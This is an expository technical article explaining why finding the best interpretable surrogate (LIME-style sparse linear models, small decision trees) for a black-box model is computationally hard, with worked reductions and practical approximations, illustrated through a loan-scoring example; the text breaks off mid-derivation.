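# Finding the best interpretable surrogate for a complex model: why it is intractable and how it is approximated

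## What a surrogate is and what "best" means

A surrogate model imitates a complex model in a form simple enough for people to read. The complex model may be a neural network with millions of parameters or a forest of a thousand decision trees. The surrogate may be a weighted sum of four features, a small decision tree or a short list of if-then rules. Surrogates are a major part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning models understandable. *Explaining Any ML Model?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2022) considers seven questions that a user might ask about a spam filter and concludes that existing algorithms address only one: how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret.

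Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a large model, $f$, which takes in forty facts about an applicant (income, debts, length of residence and so on) and returns a probability of repayment. The bank turns an applicant down and owes her a reason. For the purpose of explanation, $f$ is a black box, meaning that anyone explaining it can only submit an application and read the score. Each such evaluation is called a query.

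In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of the rule on such notices, *Comment for 1002.9*. It requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender therefore has to be both faithful to the model and brief, and these demands conflict when the model has forty interacting inputs.

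A surrogate, $g$, is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex model, $f$. If $f$ scores loan applications for a bank, an analyst can run many applications through it, record the scores, and fit $g$ to them. Fidelity is the closeness of $g$'s outputs to $f$'s outputs on a stated distribution of inputs, and the fidelity error is the shortfall. Neither depends on whether past borrowers actually repaid. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how well surrogates fit regression networks and found several with high fidelity that predicted the real target worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data. Fidelity is therefore the right measure for a surrogate meant to explain why the bank's model refused an applicant, but a poor measure of how well it predicts who will repay.

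The analyst also has to decide where the surrogate should imitate $f$. A global surrogate imitates it over the whole range of applicants, while a local surrogate does so only for applicants similar to the one who was refused. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that one simple model for everybody may miss distinct regimes, for instance if $f$ treats the self-employed quite differently from salaried staff. A local surrogate avoids that problem, but it may mislead anyone who applies it to a different applicant, since a feature that matters near one input may not matter elsewhere. Perfect global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but high average fidelity does not, because a global surrogate that agrees with $f$ on 95% of applicants may make most of its errors on applicants similar to the refused one.

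### The objective

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, put these ingredients into one formula. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), became the standard reference point for local surrogates. The explanation of the prediction at input $x$ is the surrogate $g$ that solves

$$\min_{g \in G} \; \bigl[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\bigr],$$

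that is, the $g$ at which the sum in brackets takes its smallest value. The symbols are as follows.

- $f$ is the black-box model. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to the class in question.
- $G$ is the model family, the set from which the surrogate may come, such as all linear models, and $g$ is one member of it.
- $\pi_x$ is a proximity measure. $\pi_x(z)$ is large when the input $z$ lies near $x$ and small when it lies far away.
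- $\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)$ is the fidelity error of $g$ in the neighbourhood that $\pi_x$ defines.
- $\Omega(g)$ is the complexity measure, a number that stands for how hard $g$ is to read.

The formula leaves every one of these open. For LIME itself Ribeiro and colleagues chose a weighted squared error,

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr),$$

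where $D$ is a distance and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The sum runs over sampled variations of $x$. Each variation has two forms: $z$, which $f$ can read, and $z'$, a string of zeros and ones that records which readable components are present. For a text those components are words; for an image they are patches of similar pixels. The surrogate works only on $z'$, so it can speak of words even if $f$ runs on numerical codes that nobody can interpret.

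If $f$ gives 0.30 and $g$ gives 0.40 for a variation close to the refused application, with weight 0.9, that variation adds 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the error. A distant variation with weight 0.1, where $f$ gives 0.80 and $g$ gives 0.40, adds 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016. The distant variation adds more despite its lower weight, so a wide neighbourhood can make the surrogate less accurate near the case it is supposed to explain. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* has a single-feature example in which changing $\sigma$ is enough to reverse the explanation. If a weighting over the whole population of inputs replaces $\pi_x$, the same formula describes a global surrogate.

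Changing $G$ and $\Omega$ carries the formula from one kind of surrogate to another:

| Family $G$ | A possible $g$ for the loan model | Usual $\Omega(g)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear models | 0.6 + 0.2 × (steady income) − 0.3 × (missed payment) | Number of non-zero weights |
| Decision trees | Missed payment? If yes, 0.3. If no, are debts above half of income? If yes, 0.5; if no, 0.8 | Depth, or number of leaves |
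| Falling rule lists | If two missed payments, refusal 90% likely; else if debts are high, 60%; else 10% | Number of rules |

A falling rule list is an ordered list of if-then rules in which the predicted probability drops from each rule to the next. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses the same formulation for trees, rule lists and sparse linear models, and calls the black-box model the "teacher".

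The formula applies to all these families, but values of $\Omega$ can't be compared between them. A tree of depth three and a linear model with three weights both have $\Omega = 3$, but this doesn't show which is easier to read. Renftle and colleagues point out that no universal definition of model complexity exists, which makes it difficult to choose between types of surrogate. Readability also depends on the audience. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that machine-learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while lay people would prefer a few weighted features.

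"Best" therefore means best within a chosen family, under a chosen error and a chosen complexity measure, and the best member of a family can still be bad. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an image model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no surrogate based on the presence or absence of image patches can express. A linear family likewise cannot capture $f$ when it is strongly non-linear even close to $x$. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, lists an overly simple surrogate among the causes of low fidelity, along with faulty sampling. One response is to enlarge $G$, as *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) does on the ground that a linear surrogate may miss non-linear or hierarchical decision boundaries. A richer family usually improves fidelity but makes the surrogate somewhat harder to read.

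### Penalty and budget

There are two ways to make a surrogate pay for its complexity. The penalty form charges a price for each unit:

$$\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \lambda\,\Omega(g).$$

*Context-Adaptive Inference* writes the design goal like this, with an explicit weight $\lambda$ on simplicity. (Some of the fidelity scores that it proposes, such as $R^2$, rise as the fit improves, so they have to enter with the sign reversed.) The budget form sets a ceiling and charges nothing below it:

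$$\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Omega(g) \le K.$$

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) fits logic programs to neural networks and rewrites the objective of Ribeiro and colleagues with a threshold of this kind.

The two forms can select different surrogates from the same data. Suppose that the best linear surrogates for the loan model with one, two, three and four features have errors of 0.20, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.08. A budget of $K = 4$ selects the four-feature model, because the fourth feature reduces the error slightly and adds no penalty. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.02$ per feature gives totals of 0.22, 0.16, 0.15 and 0.16, which selects the three-feature model. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.05 gives totals of 0.25, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.28, which selects the two-feature model. A budget is easier to explain, because readers can picture four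 reasons but not a $\lambda$ of 0.02. It also matches how some disclosure rules work. According to the CFPB, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders who use a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or up to five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them.

LIME's formula looks like a penalty, but for text Ribeiro and colleagues fill it in with

$$\Omega(g) = \infty \cdot \mathbb{1}\bigl[\lVert w_g \rVert_0 > K\bigr].$$

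Here $w_g$ is the list of weights in the linear surrogate, $\lVert w_g \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero weights, and the bracket equals 1 if that number exceeds $K$ and 0 otherwise. A surrogate with at most $K$ non-zero weights has no penalty (infinity times zero is taken to be zero here), so its total is just its fidelity error. A surrogate with more than $K$ has an infinite total. Minimising the sum therefore means minimising the fidelity error among surrogates with at most $K$ non-zero weights, which is the budget form written as a penalty. According to Molnar's chapter, LIME in practice optimises only the loss, and the user has to fix the complexity beforehand.

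Ribeiro and colleagues then remark that this choice of $\Omega$ "makes directly solving Eq. (1) intractable", where Eq. (1) is the objective above. They give no proof and name no complexity class. Instead, they use an approximation, K-LASSO, which picks $K$ features with a standard regression technique and then fits their weights. Most users of LIME therefore read an explanation that is defined as a minimum but that no one has shown to be one. How far such a surrogate can fall short of the best one, and whether anyone can tell, depends first on what "intractable" means.

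### What "intractable" means

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts two tasks from arithmetic. Euclid's method checks whether two whole numbers share a factor, in a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of digits in the smaller one. Trial division looks for a factor of a number by trying every smaller number, and each extra decimal digit makes it take about ten times as long. An algorithm runs in **polynomial time** if its step count grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Theorists treat polynomial-time algorithms as feasible and exponential-time ones as infeasible. They count steps in the **worst case**, which is the input of a given size that takes the algorithm longest.

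The size of the loan problem puts it within reach of brute force. There are 91,390 ways to choose four features out of forty, and a computer can try a least-squares fit on each. Choosing ten words out of a 200-word document is another matter: there are about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ choices, and at a million fits a second the search would last some 700 years. (With $K$ fixed at ten, that count grows roughly as the tenth power of the number of words, which is polynomial on paper. The encyclopedia admits the mismatch: a running time of $n^{1000}$ counts as feasible too. Sparse regression becomes hard in the formal sense when $K$ may grow with the number of features.)

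To compare how hard problems are, theorists turn them into yes-or-no questions. For the loan model, the question is whether there is a linear surrogate with at most $K$ non-zero weights and a fidelity error of at most $\varepsilon$. A **reduction** from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that translates every instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast algorithm for Y would therefore give a fast way to solve X, so Y is at least as hard as X. To prove a surrogate problem hard, theorists start from a problem already known to be hard and translate it into a question about surrogates.

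The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to need a long search. A problem is **NP-hard** if every problem in NP reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for a single NP-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Most theorists doubt that such an algorithm exists, but whether P (the class of problems solvable in polynomial time) equals NP remains open.

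Even if a problem is NP-hard, particular instances of it may be easy to solve. For example, SAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula, is NP-hard, yet large classes of the instances that arise in practice can be solved quickly. An NP-hard problem may also have a fast algorithm that finds a good answer, though not always the best one. An **approximation guarantee** is a proof that an algorithm's answer is never worse than the optimum by more than a stated factor. In the vertex cover problem, the task is to pick as few points of a network as possible so that every link touches a chosen point. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, but a simple polynomial-time algorithm never picks more than twice the minimum. A heuristic has no such guarantee, so its answer may be optimal or far off, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

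### Where approximation enters

Every method for a true black box has to approximate the fidelity error before it searches for a surrogate, because nobody can run $f$ on every input near $x$. It estimates the error from a finite number of queries, as LIME does with its sampled variations. Computing the error exactly can be intractable even for a single candidate. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) starts from an error measure for which it is PP-hard to decide whether one fixed linear surrogate stays below a given threshold. PP is a class of problems about whether more than half of all cases meet a condition, and it contains all of NP. The paper replaces that measure with one that sampling can estimate efficiently, with guarantees on the number of samples.

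Once the sample is fixed, a method must still search the family for the best surrogate. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* treats this search as the familiar part of the difficulty, with a long literature of exact encodings, greedy methods and thresholding algorithms. The search gap is the difference in objective value between the surrogate a method finds and the best one in the family on the same data. An exact solver can prove a bound on this gap, called a certificate, while a heuristic leaves the gap unknown. A small search gap does not correct for a bad sample, because a solver may find the exact optimum for queries that misrepresent $f$ around the applicant.

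Choosing $K$ or $\lambda$ is a different kind of approximation, because the number stands in for how much complexity a particular reader can take in. Renftle and colleagues conclude that the optimal surrogate depends on how its users balance fidelity against complexity, and no number of queries can determine that balance. Ribeiro and colleagues held $K$ constant and left other values to future work, though they suggested that it could be as large as the user can handle. An analyst who does not want to commit to one number can compute the Pareto-optimal surrogates and let the reader choose among them. A surrogate is Pareto-optimal if no other in the family is at least as good on both fidelity and simplicity and better on at least one.

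## Why the best surrogate is hard to find, and when it is not

A linear surrogate that uses 5 out of 100 features has 75,287,520 possible supports (sets of features with non-zero weight). A full decision tree of depth four has 15 test nodes, so with 20 yes-or-no features there are $20^{15}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{19}$, ways to assign a feature to each node. Excluding trees that test a feature twice on the same path still leaves about $5.3 \times 10^{18}$.

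These counts do not prove that the best surrogate is hard to find. There are 75,287,520 ways to pick 5 parcels out of 100, yet anyone can find the five heaviest by weighing each parcel once. Similarly, an analyst can find the depth-four tree that disagrees with $f$ on the fewest inputs in a fixed sample without checking every tree. The best subtree below a node depends only on the answers that lead to that node, whatever their order. With 20 features, there are 87,441 possible sets of at most four answers. A program can use dynamic programming to solve one small problem for each set, starting with the longest sets and working back to the root, and so find the best of the $3.3 \times 10^{19}$ trees.

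A hardness proof has to rule out every shortcut of this kind, including undiscovered ones. A reduction does this indirectly, because any shortcut for the surrogate problem would also solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

### Sparse linear surrogates

The standard hardness proof for linear surrogates is in Natarajan's *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems* (1995). Given a matrix $A$, a vector $b$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, the problem is to find the vector $w$ with the fewest non-zero entries such that $\lVert Aw - b \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$. In surrogate fitting, each row of $A$ is a sampled input, each column is a readable feature, $b$ lists the outputs of $f$, and $w$ holds the surrogate's weights.

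Natarajan reduced from a problem called exact cover by 3-sets. An instance consists of $m$ elements and a collection of triplets of them, and the question is whether some of the triplets together contain every element exactly once. Gilbert, in *Algorithms for sparse analysis*, a set of lecture slides, gives a compact version of the reduction for the case of zero error:

1. Make one row for each element and one column for each triplet. Enter 1 where the element belongs to the triplet and 0 elsewhere.
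2. Set every target in $b$ to 1.
3. Set the budget $K$ to $m/3$, the number of triplets in an exact cover.

If an exact cover exists, the surrogate that gives weight 1 to its triplets and 0 to the others outputs exactly 1 on every row, so it has zero error and stays within the budget. Conversely, suppose a surrogate with at most $m/3$ non-zero weights has zero error. The columns with non-zero weights must together reach all $m$ rows, because the surrogate outputs 0 on any row they miss. Each column is non-zero in only three rows, so at most $m/3$ columns can reach every row only if there are exactly $m/3$ of them and no two overlap. The chosen triplets are therefore an exact cover. This holds even though the weights can be any real numbers, because each weight affects only the three rows where its column is non-zero.

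With six elements and the triplets {1,2,3}, {2,3,4}, {4,5,6} and {3,5,6}, two features suffice because {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} form an exact cover. Without {4,5,6}, any two of the remaining triplets miss at least one element, so the surrogate has a squared error of at least 1 on that element's row. Allowing any squared error below 1 therefore gives the same answer as requiring zero error, so a small tolerance does not make the problem easier.

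A surrogate with a free intercept could fit these targets with an intercept of 1 and no features. Adding a row in which every feature is absent and the target is 0 prevents this. A surrogate that misses an element then has a squared error of at least $(1-c)^2 + c^2 \ge \tfrac12$, whatever its intercept $c$. With this row, the black-box model behind the instance is a very simple one that returns 1 if any feature is present and 0 if none is. The difficulty comes entirely from how the sampled inputs overlap, which matters later because the analyst usually chooses those inputs.

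The penalty form needs its own proof. In *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues found that two earlier analyses did not cover it as claimed, and they adapted Natarajan's construction to the objective $\lVert b - Aw \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_0$. An exact cover has zero error and a penalty of $\lambda m/3$. A surrogate with $q$ fewer features lowers the penalty by $\lambda q$ but leaves at least $3q$ rows at zero, which adds at least $3q$ to the error. Dropping features therefore raises the objective if $\lambda < 3$. Nguyen and colleagues leave $\lambda \ge 3$ open, but the restriction seems to come from the scale of the targets. If every target is $c$ instead of 1, each row left at zero adds $c^2$ to the error, and the same argument works for any $\lambda$ below $3c^2$.

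According to Gilbert, sparse regression with exactly $K$ features is NP-hard to approximate within any factor of the smallest error. In the construction behind this result, the smallest error is zero when an exact cover exists. Any multiple of zero is still zero, so an algorithm with even a loose approximation guarantee would have to find the exact cover.

An analyst might reasonably accept a surrogate with a few extra features and a small error. *Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) studies algorithms that are allowed both, assuming that some $k$ of the $p$ features fit all $m$ targets exactly. Its introductory theorem shows that, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution with at most $(1-\delta)\,k \ln p$ features and a squared error of at most $m^{1-\delta}$, unless SAT has an algorithm that runs in time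 $n^{O(\log\log n)}$, which is only slightly more than polynomial.

The proof starts from a reduction by Feige that turns a logical formula into a covering problem. If some assignment satisfies the formula, $k$ disjoint sets cover everything. If none does, even $(1-\delta)\,k \ln p$ sets leave something uncovered. Foster and colleagues make each set a feature, as Natarajan did, so a formula with no satisfying assignment forces a squared error of at least 1. They stack $r$ copies of the matrix vertically. Each copy adds an error of at least 1, so the total is at least $r$, which exceeds the permitted error when $r$ is large enough.

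Their main theorem rests on a stronger assumption, that some problems in NP have no randomised algorithm running in time $n^{\mathrm{polylog}(n)}$. It rules out efficient algorithms even if they may use up to $k \cdot 2^{\log^{1-\delta} p}$ features, where the factor multiplying $k$ grows faster than any power of $\log p$. The permitted error is $p^{C_1} m^{1-C_2}$ for any positive constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. This is close to the largest error for which such a result could hold, because a surrogate with all its weights at zero already achieves an error of $m$. The same limits hold if random noise corrupts the targets. The hard matrices contain only zeros and ones, like the presence-or-absence inputs that LIME gives its surrogates, so restricting surrogates to readable binary features does not avoid these limits.

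### Decision trees

Hyafil and Rivest published an early hardness proof for trees in 1976, also by reduction from exact cover by 3-sets. Their trees identify an unknown object through a series of tests, and the best tree needs the fewest tests on average. The objects are the elements of the covering problem plus three extra ones. There is a test for each triplet ("is the object one of these three?") and one for each single object. If an exact cover exists, the best tree tests the cover's triplets one after another.

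A surrogate tree splits on single features and has to reproduce the outputs of $f$ rather than tell every input apart. Learning theorists study this task as proper learning, where "proper" means that the learner has to return a tree and not another kind of model. Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988 that finding the smallest tree is NP-hard for a learner that sees only random examples of $f$, and they credited the result to Angluin.

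Unlike that learner, the builder of a surrogate can query $f$ on any input. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, explain why the older proofs do not apply in this case. In those proofs, $f$ returns 1 if the input contains at least one feature from the smallest solution of a covering problem. A learner with queries can submit inputs that contain a single feature each and read the solution off the answers. The reduction also fails because answering the learner's queries requires having already solved the covering problem. For three decades, researchers repeatedly asked whether queries made the task tractable. They had reason for optimism, because several polynomial-time query algorithms came close, for example by returning a different kind of formula instead of a tree.

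Koch and colleagues proved that finding a small, accurate tree is hard even when the learner can query $f$. Suppose that some tree with $s$ leaves computes $f$ exactly on $n$ binary features, with $s$ at most proportional to $n$. The learner may query $f$ and draw random examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and must return a tree with at most $s$ leaves that disagrees with $f$ on at most a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $\mathcal{D}$. A polynomial-time algorithm for this task would yield a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for SAT.

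The reduction starts from vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. Each point becomes a feature. The function $f$ returns 1 if exactly two points are present and a link joins them, and 0 otherwise. Anyone with a list of the links can compute $f$, and so can answer the learner's queries without knowing the smallest cover.

A small cover leads to a small tree. The tree tests the points of the cover one by one, and if all of them are absent it can return 0 at once, because every link has an end in the cover. If one of them is present, a subtree checks for a linked partner. Conversely, every correct tree contains a cover, formed by the points tested on the path that an input with no points follows. If this path tested neither end of some link, the input made up of those two ends would follow the same path and receive 0, although $f$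 returns 1 for it.

For a network of $n$ points and $m$ links, a cover of size $k$ gives a tree with at most $k + m + mn$ leaves, while a network that needs a cover of size $k'$ needs at least $k' + m$ leaves. These bounds are too loose to be useful. With 100 points and 150 links, a cover of 60 guarantees a tree of at most 15,210 leaves, and a network that needs a cover of 66 is only certain to need 216. Koch and colleagues therefore define an enlarged function with a padding parameter $\ell$, which changes the bounds to

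$$(\ell+1)(k+m) + mn \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\ell+1)(k'+m).$$

The padding multiplies every term except the troublesome $mn$. With $\ell + 1 = 10{,}000$, the smallest tree in the example has at most 2,115,000 leaves in one case and at least 2,160,000 in the other, so its size shows which network it came from. Telling such networks apart is NP-hard even when the two cover sizes differ by a small constant factor.

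One gap remains, because a tree that may make a few mistakes could be much smaller than an exact one. Koch and colleagues close it by concentrating $\mathcal{D}$ on a small set of inputs, chosen so that any tree that agrees with $f$ on all of them must be large. A further construction extends the result from very small errors to a constant error rate.

The proof also holds if the learner receives a full description of $f$ and $\mathcal{D}$, even when that description is a decision tree. Access to the model's internals therefore doesn't remove the difficulty in the worst case. The hardness result also covers finding the smallest single tree that reproduces a forest (a "born-again" tree), since one tree is a forest of size one.

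Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) showed in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* that even finding a tree at most twice as large as necessary is NP-hard, and that the same is true for any constant factor. They first establish a small gap by showing that no efficient learner can guarantee a tree within a factor of $1 + \delta$ of the smallest. They then combine the outputs of $r$ separate copies of the function with exclusive-or, which returns 1 when an odd number of the copies return 1. This raises the gap to $(1+\delta)^r$, so seventy copies turn a gap of 1% into a factor of two.

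The fastest known algorithm for finding a smallest tree takes time $2^{O(n)}$, where $n$ is the number of features. In 1989, Ehrenfeucht and Haussler found a much faster algorithm that runs in time $n^{O(\log s)}$, where $s is the number of leaves in the smallest tree, but the tree it returns may also have $n^{O(\log s)}$ leaves. If we ignore the constants, with 40 features and a smallest tree of 16 leaves, the algorithm could return a tree with $40^4$, or about 2.6 million, leaves, which is too many for anyone to read even if the tree has excellent fidelity.

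### When the error depends on the explanation

So far the error of a candidate surrogate has been easy to compute on the sample, and only the search has been hard. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) consider an objective for which both parts are hard. Features take the values $+1$ and $-1$, and $x$ is the input whose prediction needs explaining. The relevance error of a weight vector $w$ is

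$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[\tfrac14\,(f(z) - f(x))^2 \;\big|\; w \cdot z = w \cdot x\bigr].$$

The condition after the bar restricts the average to inputs that the explanation cannot distinguish from $x$. For a classifier that returns $+1$ or $-1$, the result is the share of those inputs that the model classifies differently from $x$. In an example from the paper, the model approves a loan and the explanation consists of a high income and a low debt ratio. A relevance error of 0.02 means that the model rejects 2% of applicants with a high income and a low debt ratio. Fidelity error, by contrast, compares the surrogate with $f$ on every input in the neighbourhood. Koriche and colleagues also require $w \cdot x = f(x)$, so that the explanation reproduces the prediction at $x$, and they allow at most $k$ non-zero weights.

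An exact algorithm for this problem has to choose a support and then average over exponentially many inputs for that support. The matching complexity class is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$. It contains the problems a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could guess a solution and then consult an oracle for PP, the class of majority questions.

The model problem for this class is E-MAJ-SAT. Given a logical formula and a number $\kappa$, the task is to decide whether there is an assignment of the first $\kappa$ variables, called a witness, such that most assignments of the remaining variables satisfy the formula. For example, if the formula is "($a$ or $b$) and ($a$ or $c$)" and $\kappa = 1$, setting $a$ to true is a witness because the formula is then satisfied in all four cases for $b$ and $c$. If $a$ is false, the formula is satisfied in only one of those cases.

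Wäldchen and colleagues had already proved in 2021 that a related problem is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard for neural networks. In their version, an explanation is a set of unweighted features held at their values in $x$. Koriche and colleagues build on the construction in that proof, which works as follows.

The network has two inputs for each of the first $\kappa$ variables, and $x$ gives them opposite values, so one stands for true and the other for false. Holding one of the pair at its value in $x$ amounts to choosing a truth value for that variable. With a budget of $k = \kappa$, an explanation can make one choice per variable. Let $C$ be the set of inputs that share the held values, and let EQ be the event that the two inputs of every pair agree. The circuit at the core of the network returns $+1$ with probability

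$$q(C) = \tfrac12 + \bigl(\Pr[\varphi \mid C, \mathrm{EQ}] - \tfrac12\bigr)\Pr[\mathrm{EQ} \mid C],$$

where $\varphi$ is the formula. This exceeds one half exactly when EQ is possible and $\varphi$ is more likely than not to hold under the chosen truth values. The margin can be tiny. With three variables and a 75% chance that $\varphi$ holds, $q$ is $0.5 + 0.25/8 \approx 0.531$. A final adjustment to the network converts "above one half" into "relevance error at most $1 - \tau$", for whatever threshold $\tau$ the problem specifies.

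This argument does not carry over directly to linear explanations, because weights can cancel. With $x = (+1, -1, +1)$ and $w = (1, 1, 0)$, the input $(-1, +1, +1)$ gives the same weighted sum as $x$ although it differs from $x$ on both weighted features. A linear explanation therefore selects a union of subcubes, where a subcube is the set of all inputs that have the same fixed values on certain features. One of these subcubes contains $x$, but others may not, and the explanation's low error may come from one of the others. Koriche and colleagues deal with this in three steps.

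**Extraction.** Under the uniform distribution, all the subcubes that $w$ selects have the same size, so the relevance error of $w$ is the average of theirs. At least one subcube therefore has an error no higher than that of $w$. For example, if $w$ selects two subcubes with errors of 0.30 and 0.10, its error is 0.20, and the second subcube's error is lower. Any good linear explanation thus yields a good subcube, though that subcube may not contain $x$.

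**Shielding.** An explanation might also fix inputs unrelated to the first $\kappa$ variables. To prevent this, Koriche and colleagues replace each of those inputs with the parity (odd or even) of $k+1$ new ones. An explanation can fix at most $k$ features, so at least one of the new inputs stays free, and the parity is still equally likely to be odd or even. With $k = 2$, for instance, knowing two of the three new inputs reveals nothing about the parity of all three. Fixing shielded inputs is therefore useless, and only the paired inputs matter.

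**Alignment.** Suppose some subcube with at most $k$ fixed features meets the threshold, whether or not it contains $x$. Shielding means that only its paired inputs count, so $q(C)$ exceeds one half and, averaged over the truth values still open, $\varphi$ holds in most cases. At least one assignment must do as well as the average, and that assignment is a witness. Fixing the corresponding inputs at their values in $x$ then gives a subcube that contains $x$ and also meets the threshold. Subcubes that don't contain $x$ may still have lower errors, but they can't change the yes-or-no answer.

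Conversely, a subcube around $x$ that fixes the features in a set $S$ yields a linear explanation in which each feature $j$ in $S$ has weight $x_j/|S|$. The weighted sum equals 1, the value of $f(x)$ in the construction, only for inputs that agree with $x$ on all of $S$, so no cancellation can occur. A linear explanation that meets the threshold therefore exists exactly when the formula has a witness. This proves that the problem is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard for networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), for every fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

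The theorem assumes that the algorithm receives the whole network. Having only query access can't make the task easier, because an algorithm that has the network can compute the answer to any query. But the additional difficulty comes from the conditional average. An analyst who minimises fidelity error instead avoids the counting problem but gets a looser guarantee.

### Worst cases and small budgets

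All these theorems concern the worst case, and as Gilbert notes, matrices that arise in practice are far from arbitrary. The hard matrices in Natarajan's proof encode a covering problem in the pattern of sampled inputs. An analyst who perturbs an application at random has no reason to expect that pattern.

There is little theoretical evidence that random samples make the problem hard. According to *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (2025), researchers have not agreed on even a conjectured hard instance of sparse regression with a random matrix. The paper makes no assumption about the matrix but assumes that the true support is chosen uniformly at random. Its result is of limited use for surrogates because it also assumes that the targets come from a sparse linear model plus noise. A neural network's outputs need not be close to any sparse linear model, and the features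 that matter to it are hardly a random selection.

The difficulty of finding a good tree depends heavily on the distribution of inputs. Koch and colleagues contrast their 2023 theorem, which allows any distribution, with an algorithm that Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan published in 2022 for the uniform distribution. That algorithm uses queries to learn trees properly in time $\mathrm{poly}(n) \cdot s^{O(\log\log s)}$, which is almost polynomial. Mehta and Raghavan had earlier shown how to convert certain other representations of a function into an approximating tree no larger than the smallest exact one. Their construction takes quasi-polynomial time, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. A global surrogate for loan applicants could not rely on either result, because real applicants are not uniformly distributed, but a local surrogate fitted to coin-flip perturbations is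 closer to the uniform case.

The difficulty also depends on the budget. Trying every support takes about $p^K$ least-squares fits for $p$ features, which is polynomial in $p$ if $K$ is fixed. At a million fits per second, choosing five features out of 100 would take only 75 seconds, but choosing ten words out of 200 would take centuries. Trees behave similarly. The number of subproblems in the dynamic program grows roughly as $(2n)^D$ for depth $D$, which is polynomial if the depth is fixed. The trees in the theorem of Koch and colleagues can have as many leaves as there are features, or more, while a tree meant for people to read has perhaps ten leaves, however many features there are. Formal NP-hardness is therefore mostly irrelevant for surrogates of readable size, and the practical obstacle is the size of the exponent, $K$ or $D$.

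That exponent probably can't be reduced by much in the worst case. *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* (Gupte and Vaikuntanathan, 2021) shows that no algorithm improves on brute force over the $p^K$ supports if any of several popular conjectures holds. One of these conjectures concerns finding the group of $k$ mutually linked points in a network with the best total weight. *Hardness and Algorithms for Robust and Sparse Optimization* (2022) gives a similar lower bound for robust regression, in which the analyst may discard $k$ bad measurements, and algorithms for both problems with running times close to that bound.

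Solvers often do far better than these bounds suggest. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that the best solvers for mixed-integer linear programs have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, thanks to better algorithms and hardware. It also describes an exact method for sparse regression, built for graphics processors, that handles problems with up to 100,000 features. Such solvers discard large groups of supports by proving that none can beat the best one found so far. How many they can discard depends on the data, so these results show that many real instances are manageable but don't guarantee that the next one will be.

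### An easy case: independent features

One common way of building a local surrogate requires no search over supports. Suppose the analyst perturbs each feature independently, leaves the intercept free and outside the budget, and measures error as the expected squared difference. Suppose also that she knows the expectations exactly and that every feature has nonzero variance. The surrogate is $g(z) = c + \sum_{j \in S} w_j z_j$, where the support $S$ contains at most $K$ features.

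For any choice of weights, the best intercept makes the average of $g$ equal the average of $f$. What remains of the error is a variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Bigl(f - \sum_{j \in S} w_j z_j\Bigr) = \mathrm{Var}(f) - 2\sum_{j \in S} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, z_j) + \sum_{j \in S} w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z_j).$$

In general this expansion would also contain a term $2 w_i w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_j)$ for each pair of features, but independence makes all of these zero. Each weight now appears only in its own terms, so the analyst can choose it without regard to the others. The best value is $w_j = \mathrm{Cov}(f, z_j)/\mathrm{Var}(z_j)$, and substituting it gives

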